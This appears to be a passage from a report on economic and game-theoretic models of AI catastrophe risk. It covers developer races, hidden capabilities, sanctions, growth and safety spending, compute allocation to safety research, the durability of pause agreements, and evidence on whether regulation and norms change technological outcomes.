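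Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about states. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its opponent does. In this model's terms, they claim that the world is not in the racing-only region. That is an empirical claim about hazards and profits, and the fact that the model has a middle region is not evidence for it.

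A firm's expectations can also depend on whether it thinks its rival is rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing but can't restart, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. In the case where each firm would prefer to stop if the other did, every equilibrium under low trust is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

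### Hidden capabilities

A firm can match its rival's speed only if it can observe that speed, and AI companies often have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version of the model in which a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time L before the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of L × (1 − g), which its rival can't undo by racing afterwards.

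If the hazard is below the lower cut-off, firms won't pace even with a very short delay. If it is above the upper cut-off, pacing is possible with any delay. Between the two, pacing is possible only if the delay, L, is short enough. With the example's numbers, the longest delay that allows pacing is 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15 and only four months at a hazard of 0.11. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

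Outside evaluators who track internal systems could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to such disclosure. They assume in their calculation that internal systems create neither profit nor danger before deployment. If an internal system can cause a disaster, secrecy is more harmful than they calculate.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises risk, while here it makes restraint easier. The results differ partly because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they have no later chance to reward restraint or respond to a breach. Learning that a rival is close can therefore only tempt them to cut corners.

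Even when firms can respond, more transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that can detect quickly whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, but if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though still faster detection can restore it. A modeller should specify what the firms can observe and when, instead of giving transparency a single positive or negative weight.

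### Sanctions and the length of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled firms that copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best response. Two firms compete over W rounds for a final prize B and share a market income b in each round. Unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development, but with probability p the firm loses everything it has gained.

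In a short race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, with s at 1.5 and p at 0.4, two safe firms share the prize and average 50 per round each. The market income of 4 per round is small enough to ignore at first. Two unsafe firms would average 75 each because they finish sooner, but the risk of losing everything reduces this to 45. An unsafe firm facing a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 90.

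Both firms do better if both are safe, but unsafe development spreads because it wins against safe rivals. Han and colleagues find this conflict whenever the risk p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33 and 78 per cent when s is 1.5. At higher risk, firms become safe of their own accord. If the risk is below this range, firms do better when all of them are unsafe than when all are safe.

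In the model, a firm found to be unsafe loses its market income for that round. This penalty hardly matters in the short race, because even if regulators caught every violation, an unsafe firm would lose only a few units of income per round while competing for a prize worth 100 per round. In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so market income decides the outcome. Under the model's payoffs, catching about one violation in four is then enough for firms that always comply to do better than firms that never do. Firms that start safe and then copy their rival's last move can limit unsafe development with even less monitoring.

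A regulator's weight therefore depends on how close developers think they are to the prize. If executives came to believe that decisive AI was two years away instead of twenty, the same inspections and penalties would have less effect. With the numbers above, a sanction that took away the prize would still work in the short race if the chance of losing the prize for a violation exceeded 63 per cent.

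Han and colleagues also conclude that in long races where the risk is fairly low, regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. However, they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff. The conclusion might not hold if a disaster also harmed people outside the race, as most disasters in AI risk models would.

### Testing the shared assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard and the position of the safety threshold. Real developers know neither and may disagree. In the example, a firm that thought the hazard was 0.05 instead of 0.15 would value joint racing at 6.7 and joint pacing at 5, so it would race. Even a rival that estimated the hazard correctly might then be unable to sustain pacing. The assumption that firms know these things may be the model's least realistic, because informed people's estimates of existential risk from AI differ more than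 a hundredfold, as the earlier comparison of worried and sceptical forecasters showed.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about profit, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of the harm to society. But some developers may have stronger reasons to race than profit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government that expects a rival's victory to end its independence has an enmity close to 1, meaning that it considers that victory almost as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

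The model also simplifies by assuming that safety progresses at a fixed speed g. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption about two identical players and lists it as a limitation. Even if nobody chooses to spend more on safety (the next section covers models with that choice), g might depend on the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that some people argue alignment researchers need more capable systems to study and to assist them. If so, slower development would also slow safety progress, and pacing firms would have to move more slowly than the model suggests. If a race left researchers too little time to study each system, g would instead fall during the race.

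Most of these results come from models with two or three developers. Adding more usually makes restraint harder. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 with three and 81 with four, though this assumes that each new lab brings its own compute. Han and colleagues find that with more firms, unsafe development spreads against the firms' common interest over a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe firm. But Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut corners.

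The number of developers may matter less than how unevenly competition is spread among them. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran Han and colleagues' race on different networks of competitors. When every firm had the same number of competitors, the results barely changed. When a few firms had many competitors and most had few, unsafe development became less common in almost all the conditions tested. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole industry by concentrating on a few firms. A model that treats all developers as identical can't represent that option and might overstate how much regulation the industry needs.

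## Modelling how safety effort and policy respond to risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, safety progresses at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. But slower development may give safety researchers more time, and governments may spend more on protection as they become richer or more frightened. Faster technology then affects risk both directly and through these responses. If one effect raises risk and the other lowers it, the larger effect determines whether technology's weight is positive or negative.

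### Slowing down without learning anything

Suppose a full-speed path carries a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Half of the hazard is state risk, from time spent at each capability level, and half is step risk, from the advances themselves. If developers take the same steps at half the pace, they spend twice as long at each level, so state risk doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 while step risk stays at 0.69. The total hazard rises to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 per cent.

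The slower path is safer only if researchers use the extra time to make the systems less dangerous. If their added knowledge multiplies the total hazard by a factor f, the slower path's hazard becomes 2.08 × f, which is below the faster path's 1.39 only when f is below two thirds. A factor of 0.8 still leaves the risk at 81 per cent, while 0.5 lowers it to 65 per cent.

This threshold depends on the split between state risk and step risk. If state risk makes up a share w of the original hazard, the slower path is safer only if f is below 1/(1 + w). Any learning makes the slower path safer when all the risk is step risk, but the added knowledge must cut the hazard by more than half when it is all state risk.

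### Growth and the willingness to pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise the argument about time. In their first model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. The time a civilisation spends at each level is one divided by the speed at which it passes through, so the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where δ(A) is the hazard at level A. Doubling the speed over some range of levels halves the risk from that range. This is true even if those levels are more dangerous than today's, because the civilisation would have had to pass through them anyway.

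The result applies only if later technology lowers the hazard fast enough to keep H finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. It is also certain if technology stops for good while some hazard remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs again.

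Their second model gives a reason for the hazard to fall. A planner chooses x, the fraction of possible consumption that society enjoys, and gives up the rest through bans on risky production or spending on safety:

consumption = A × x

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society can lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If β were no larger than α, only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe.

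While society is poor, extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and a catastrophe would destroy more, so the planner starts to lower x. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. Some have also found it in models of pollution.

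How far the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the benefit from consumption has an upper limit, and the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with α at 1, β at 2, γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2 per cent a year. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rises for another 25 years, peaks at about 0.18 per cent and then declines, eventually at 0.4 per cent a year. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

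These parameters also show that technology's weight can change sign. Suppose that some time after the peak, technology is temporarily 10 per cent more advanced. With x fixed, the hazard rises by 10 per cent. If the planner responds, x falls by 5.6 per cent, so consumption is 3.9 per cent higher and the hazard is 1.9 per cent lower. Before the peak, the planner isn't yet making any sacrifices, so the hazard rises by 10 per cent in either case.

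### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "transition risk" for what this report calls step risk. To include it, they multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts. Without any policy response, faster progress leaves transition risk unchanged if ζ is 1, lowers it if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. The half-speed example assumed that ζ is 1. A value above 1 could describe experiments that are more dangerous when many happen at once, perhaps because the same few people must supervise them all.

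A planner who is already making sacrifices for safety raises the threshold from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1). For example, with a ζ of 1.5 and the simulation's β and γ, briefly doubling the pace increases the risk from the technologies developed in that period by 41 per cent if policy is fixed, but lowers it by 38 per cent if the planner responds.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit because it assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own.

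In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper, faster growth is not always safer. According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate can be finite when risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, though it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they add that this rate "may easily be high", and that below it faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

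The safest speed depends on the balance between state risk and step risk. For example, with ζ at 2 and no policy response, doubling the speed halves state risk and doubles step risk. If each now makes up half of the cumulative hazard of 1.39, the current speed is safest. If step risk makes up four fifths, half the current speed is safest, and slowing to it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 67 per cent.

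2PM concludes that slowing down doesn't reduce long-run risk, but the passage it quotes allows for speeds at which slowing down is safer. The results also concern an acceleration that brings every technology forward equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a boom in AI that left vaccines and cybersecurity at their old pace could make catastrophe more likely.

### How much risk a planner would accept

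In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk a planner would accept in exchange for the growth that transformative AI could bring. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The answer depends on preferences, above all on whether the benefits of consumption have an upper limit. In their main model, the planner does not control the path of technology.

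A simplified version of the choice shows why. Suppose people consume ten times the amount at which life is just worth living, and a new AI system will either kill everyone at once or permanently multiply consumption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that a planner would accept, using the same γ as before.

| γ | Consumption rises 1,000-fold | Consumption rises 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
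| 1 | 75% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% |

When γ is 1, the benefits of consumption have no upper limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk of extinction. When γ is 2, the planner already has 90 per cent of the benefit that consumption can ever provide, so no gain can justify more than a 10 per cent risk.

Growiec and Prettner find that with realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. Only unlimited benefits from consumption overturn this result, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

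A risk model that assumes an optimal planner therefore contains a value judgement. Two modellers could agree on every fact about the technology and still forecast different hazards, because one thinks society will tolerate more danger. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world now spends far too little on AI safety. If they are right, governments aren't behaving like the planner in these models.

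### The planner objection

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion, Carl Shulman objected to an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. He argued that the fear of being conquered can lead states to spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Two rival states must each weigh the shared danger against their own defeat, which a single planner weighing consumption against everyone's risk doesn't have to do. Another participant agreed and thought such a simple model should have little influence on anyone's beliefs. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which critiqued the early version and was written with Trammell's input, also advised readers not to change their views much because of that version.

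The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the early model on different grounds, according to a forum *Summary* of his work. He objected that consumption drives existential risk in the model, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem. It makes the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still needs β to exceed α so that sacrifices can outpace the danger.

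The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) replaces the planner with competitors. If racing makes them richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop, so the wealth effect doesn't require a planner. But the outcome is often worse than a planner would choose. The model also doesn't fully address Shulman's point that a state may keep racing out of fear even when it has little to gain in consumption.

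Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could shrink or reverse the effect of acceleration. But they argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They say they aren't arguing against regulation, because in their model much of the benefit of growth comes from strict regulation arriving sooner.

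This reply shows what to look for, but not whether the failure is that bad. Evidence in the paper's own appendix suggests that the current failure is severe. The appendix uses an estimate by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that well-chosen spending of $400 billion over a decade would cut existential risk in that decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or less. That would remove at least 5 per cent of the risk for less than 0.1 per cent of world consumption over the period. Governments that forgo this spending aren't balancing consumption against safety as the planner does. It is harder to know whether they will still forgo it when the danger is greater.

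### What goes wrong when policy is a fixed input

The table uses the simulation's parameters to give a rough estimate, for the next hundred years, of how lasting the failure would have to be. It assumes that the hazard peaks at the same level of technology in both columns and that, once policy responds, the hazard follows the planner's path and falls at its long-run rate.

| When policy starts to respond | Technology grows 2% a year | Technology grows 3% a year |
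|---|---|---|
| When the planner would | 14% | 13% |
| 25 years later | 15% | 15% |
| 50 years later | 20% | 24% |
| Not within the century | 29% | 50% |

Faster growth slightly reduces the chance of catastrophe if policy responds on time, makes no difference if policy is 25 years late, and increases the chance if the delay is longer. The same technology can therefore have a negative, zero or positive weight, depending on how late policy responds.

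A modeller who treats policy as a fixed input is choosing the bottom row, perhaps unknowingly. The planner makes no sacrifices for safety at today's level of technology, so holding current policy constant means setting x to 1 for the whole century. Faster growth would then appear to add about 20 percentage points of risk. If policy would respond on time, faster growth would instead reduce risk. The opposite mistake is to assume that a strict policy will stay in place, when a race might lead governments to relax it.

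Holding policy fixed also hides the value of institutions. The ability to respond later is worth 15 points over the century if technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and about 37 points if it grows by 3 per cent. Institutions would appear to contribute nothing if we looked only at present sacrifices, because x is already at 1. A model with a single fixed score for institutions can't show that faster growth makes a responsive government more valuable.

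A better approach is to model a rule for how policy changes. The modeller specifies what triggers a response, how long it takes and how far it goes, then varies each one. The delay matters most when the danger arrives quickly. A two-year wait for a law would make little difference in the table above, but it could outlast the whole dangerous period in the AI scenarios that follow.

### Safety research on a scale of months

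The economist Li Gan published several models in November 2026 that share one description of an AI lab. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides the lab's compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The main equations are

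pace of capability = φ(F) × (compute for capability research)^0.5

growth of S = σ × y(share of compute for safety research)

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of capability] × e^(−S)

Here φ(F) is how productive an AI system of capability F is at research, σ is the productivity of safety research, and y increases with the share of compute that safety research receives. The hazard combines state risk, h, and step risk, k. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both, and the hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69.

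At full speed, the lab puts half its compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety. It goes from 0 to 1 on the capability scale in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and describes them as judgements, not estimates. Gan then assumes that state and step risk are equal, and that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the scale, which the lab covers in the last three months.

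Gan based σ on the same example, in which a strict safety regime cuts the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, and chose the value so that a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect. With this value, a year of ordinary safety research cuts all later hazard by 64 per cent. The estimates of both the danger and the effect of safety research therefore rest on one group's opinions, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

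The table applies this calibration to the lab that halves its pace. We keep the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, and assume that state and step risk are equal at every capability level and that safety research continues at its ordinary monthly rate.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's value | Chance of catastrophe at half pace |
|---|---|
| Zero | 87.5% |
| One quarter | 77% |
| One half | 66% |
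| The same | 43% |

The slower path becomes safer once the productivity of safety research reaches about 30 per cent of Gan's value. The claim that slowing down helps therefore holds even if Gan's value is much too high, but the estimated size of the benefit does not.

### Promises that depend on productivity

A regulator might promise to cap the monthly hazard and to delay each capability by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises if the cap is about 1 per cent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all the lab's compute, this takes 17.2 months at the fitted productivity, or 2.9 months per halving. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30 (57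 per cent) of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

One policy needs a productivity only about 21 per cent above that minimum. The lab first devotes all its compute to safety, then follows the full-speed development path later than planned. Because its compute doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late can follow the path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which frees the rest for safety work. At the productivity it needs, this policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services.

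The best time to pause also depends on research productivity. An early pause protects against more of the hazard, but researchers may learn more from the stronger systems available later. Under Gan's calibration, a six-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety research and no growth in compute during the pause, cuts the risk from 75 to 57 per cent. The same pause at month 15 cuts it only to 70 per cent, because a quarter of the hazard has already passed and the lab spends the pause with a more dangerous system. If researchers learned twice as fast during the later pause, the risk would be 60 per cent, still slightly worse than pausing early. If they learned three times as fast, the later pause would be better, with a risk of 52 per cent.

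So the advice to pause early still holds if research productivity rises moderately, but not if it rises by a very large amount. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the monthly cap.

Gan (2026) varies the 75 per cent full-speed risk in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The policy takes compute from customers, mostly early on, and gives it to safety research. It cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent. These reductions are 24 and 11 percentage points, but in both cases the policy removes about half the cumulative hazard. People can therefore use this model to estimate the relative effect of a safety policy without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but the reduction in percentage points depends on the full-speed risk they assume.

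The full-speed risk also doesn't affect whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research. That choice depends mostly on how much of the lab's compute customers could use once development finished. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers causes the smaller loss if their share would then be above 63.5 per cent. Below that, customers lose less from a late finish, and slowing capability research as well makes the overall loss smaller.

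### Agreements that wear out

Gan's models described so far cover one lab or one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind. The rival initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

A safety rule in the leading country can increase global risk. In Gan's calibration, a monthly cap on the hazard lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the global chance of one if the rival keeps racing. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. A model of the leading country alone would miss the rival's effect and wrongly show the cap reducing overall risk.

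If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each could gain by secretly continuing. Gan finds that a voluntary agreement can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement, though racing also remains an equilibrium.

The pause requires more monitoring over time because both countries' compute keeps growing. A country that starts cheating later has more chips and can reach the frontier faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, a rival that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that starts 24 months in would need only 5.7. The agreement stops being worthwhile when this time falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

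| Conditions | How long countries can sustain the agreement |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These dates depend on the payoffs Gan assumed and on the assumption that the rival always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrank, the agreement could fail sooner. The direction of the result is more secure than the dates because it requires only that compute grows and that monitoring costs rise as the response time shortens.

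The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. A risk model could represent that agreement as a fixed reduction in the hazard for all five years. But on Gan's baseline numbers, the two countries would stop having enough reason to maintain the pause more than three years before it was due to end, and the model would still apply the full reduction for those years.

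## Estimating the effect of institutions and norms

Gan's results on how long an agreement would last depend on assumed payoffs. Records of real rules and accidents could replace some such assumptions, but simply comparing the two can mislead even about the direction of an effect. Governments often regulate because something has gone wrong, so periods with many accidents also tend to have many rules.

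### When incidents cause regulation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of regulation lowers incidents by 0.5 and each incident raises regulation by 0.8:

incidents = −0.5 × regulation + u

regulation = 0.8 × incidents + v

Here u stands for everything else that affects incidents, such as a new and poorly understood kind of AI system. Everything else that affects regulation, such as an election, goes into v. Solving the two equations together gives

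incidents = (u − 0.5v) / 1.4

regulation = (0.8u + v) / 1.4

If u and v are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between incidents and regulation is 0.3/1.96, and the variance of regulation is 1.64/1.96. The slope from a regression of incidents on regulation is the covariance divided by the variance, or about +0.18. An analyst who treated this slope as a causal effect would conclude that regulation causes incidents, although each unit of regulation prevents half an incident.

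The answer depends on which disturbances happen to be larger.

| Variance of u (incidents) | Variance of v (regulation) | Regression result | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +0.76 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.18 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.39 | −0.5 |

A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its bias. The third row also shows that finding no correlation is poor evidence that regulation has no effect.

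Giving the variables dates, as in a causal diagram, solves part of the problem. Suppose regulation responds to last year's incidents instead of this year's. If each year's disturbances are unrelated to earlier ones, the regression now gives the correct −0.5. But if four fifths of the disturbance to incidents carries over to the next year, it gives −0.19. Dangerous periods in AI probably last more than a year, since a new kind of system stays in use.

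Regulation can also change how many incidents people hear about. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and 30 per cent become public. A new law cuts the true number to 75 but requires companies to report more, so 60 per cent become public. The number of publicly known incidents rises from 30 to 45, even though the true number fell by a quarter.

### Where outside variation could come from

An analyst can recover the −0.5 by using an **instrumental variable**, something that changes regulation and has no other connection with incidents. Suppose an election fought over other issues raises v by 1. Regulation then rises by 1/1.4, or 0.71, and incidents fall by 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. Dividing the change in incidents by the change in regulation gives −0.5.

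Regulation rises by only 0.71 because the drop in incidents weakens the demand for rules. A campaigner deciding whether to push for one more unit of regulation therefore needs the figure of −0.36, while a modeller needs −0.5 for the arrow from regulation to incidents. (The difference resembles the one between total and direct effects.)

The method fails if the election affects incidents other than through the rules. For example, a government that tightens the rules might also subsidise data centres. If the subsidy raises u by 0.2, the calculation gives −0.26, about half the true effect.

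Suitable variation is rare for frontier AI. A handful of companies build the leading systems and sell them in many countries, so a rule in one country can change the product everywhere and leave no unaffected group for comparison. Governments also write rules in response to the systems whose dangers the analyst wants to measure. Comparing models just above and just below a legal threshold for training compute may not be fair either, because developers choose how much compute to use, and those with the most to hide may stay just below the threshold.

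### Technological determinism

If data on AI cannot fix the weight of institutions, the history of older technologies might narrow it. Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on whether anyone controls technological change. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he separated several claims that people call technological determinism:

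- Technological politics is the claim that people pursue political aims through design. Planners built the straight boulevards of Paris partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly.
- Technological momentum is the claim that large systems become hard to change once they exist. A city that spread out to suit cars can't easily become a dense city for pedestrians.
- Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner went further and described technology as a force with its own direction, which people mostly serve.

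These claims imply different weights. Under technological politics, the designer's purpose explains the outcome. Under momentum, early decisions have much more weight than later ones, so a rule on data centres would have more effect before companies build them than afterwards.

Dafoe's own explanation, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, relies on competition. When opponents of determinism say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through it, he replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

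Scale matters to Dafoe's account because this kind of selection works on many groups over long periods. Sociologists who study how engineers developed the bicycle or the aeroplane find rival visions and dead ends. Someone who plots chip density over decades finds a trend so regular that no individual decision seems to affect it. Dafoe thinks the sociologists were right about their own questions but wrong to dismiss the larger patterns. A regulator could therefore have a large weight in explaining which company releases a system, in what form and in which year, but a small weight in explaining whether such systems ever exist.

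How small the effect of a norm is depends on how large an advantage the technology gives. Suppose one of ten equal states adopts a technology that makes its resources grow 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. That state would need about 111 years to acquire half of all resources, or about 23 years with a 10 per cent advantage. The other states would probably adopt the technology before then, but a norm against a technology with a modest advantage could still last for generations. The theory also allows for restraint where other states can punish whoever adopts the technology, because punishment reduces the advantage.

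In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economic historian Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued for a weaker determinism. He claimed that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, because each depends on earlier knowledge and on skills in other industries. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but nobody could make an economical steam engine until metalworkers could cast large, accurate cylinders. Heilbroner also cited the frequency of simultaneous inventions and the rarity of sudden leaps. He was more cautious about technology's effects on society. The Soviet Union and the United States had similar machinery under different political systems, and he concluded that the computer would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats but might bring either capitalists or commissars.

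Even if inventions come in a set order, societies can differ in how quickly they move through it and what they do at each stage. Most AI policies try to change one or both of these. Heilbroner's evidence therefore supports giving technology a large weight when forecasting which capabilities come next, but it offers much less support for doing so when forecasting harm.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that recent scenarios where people gradually lose control to AI are too deterministic. They include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as growing dependence on AI, but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition. In the illustrative equations, this is equivalent to setting the 0.8 coefficient to zero. A disturbance that adds one incident then leaves one extra incident, rather than the 0.71 it leaves when the response is included.

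Jedlička shows that such responses are plausible, but not that they are strong enough. Jedlička describes the historical analogies as mainly heuristic, and one of them is a counterexample. People reacted strongly to the danger of nuclear weapons, but much of the reaction sped up the technology, as governments spent more on military science after the Manhattan Project.

### The case for institutions

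The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give institutions more weight because they also consider what happens after a technology is invented. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products and the diffusion of those products through society. Language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and diffusion begins when individuals use it to make simple apps. He sees a large gap between models and products, and notes that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

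Each stage gives institutions another chance to act. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, an insurer can decline to cover it, and a professional body can forbid its members to rely on it, all without slowing the research. If harm comes from use, a model that links capability directly to harm omits these decisions.

The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is sound but incomplete, because the speed of diffusion also matters less when harm doesn't require wide use. Suppose 1,000 organisations could use a dangerous system and a rule stops 990 of them. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the rule prevents 99 per cent of it. But if each user has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule only lowers the chance of at least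 one catastrophe from near certainty to 89 per cent, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. The weight given to the rule therefore depends on the kind of harm being modelled.

Institutional economics challenges Dafoe's mechanism more directly. The economist Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game, including laws and informal norms. Those rules help determine what a competitor can win, so competition does not come before institutions.

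Economists often illustrate the power of institutions with Korea. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided the country along a line of latitude, for reasons that had little to do with the economic prospects of either half. This is a rare case in which differences in institutions were imposed from outside. Income per person in the South is now more than twenty times that in the North. However, because the two halves differ in almost every rule, researchers can use the comparison to estimate the effect of a whole political and economic system, but not that of a single licensing law.

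### Two technologies that people held back

Strong determinism predicts that people will not forgo a profitable technology for long. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for counterexamples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers).

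The best-known form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested it in 1974, and an essay by the chemist Paul Crutzen revived interest in 2006. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of this century, and attributes the failure to pursue it partly to opposition from scientists. Norms have stopped some research. Harvard scientists planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 to test equipment without releasing any particles. No law forbade the flight, but they called it off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, and later abandoned the project.

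Most of the estimated value of deployment lies decades ahead and would go to the whole world, while the state that acted would take the blame for any drought that followed. Governments might not have deployed the technology by now even if no scientist had objected. The norm therefore has a large weight if the outcome is research by 2026, but perhaps almost none if it is deployment by then. The norm will face a stronger test if warming becomes expensive enough for a large country to want to act alone.

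Nuclear power allows a better comparison, because many countries had access to the same technology and used it differently. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors and the United States just under a fifth, while Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Differences this large are hard to explain by the technology. But they don't isolate the effect of safety regulation, because fuel prices, state ownership and electricity demand also differed. American utilities, for example, were already cancelling reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so attributing the whole decline in orders to the accident and the rules that followed would overstate their effect.

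The 2011 Fukushima disaster comes closer to outside variation because it happened in Japan and did not make German reactors more dangerous. Even so, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months, while France kept its reactors running. The accident's effect depended on each country's norms and was large only where a strong anti-nuclear movement already existed.

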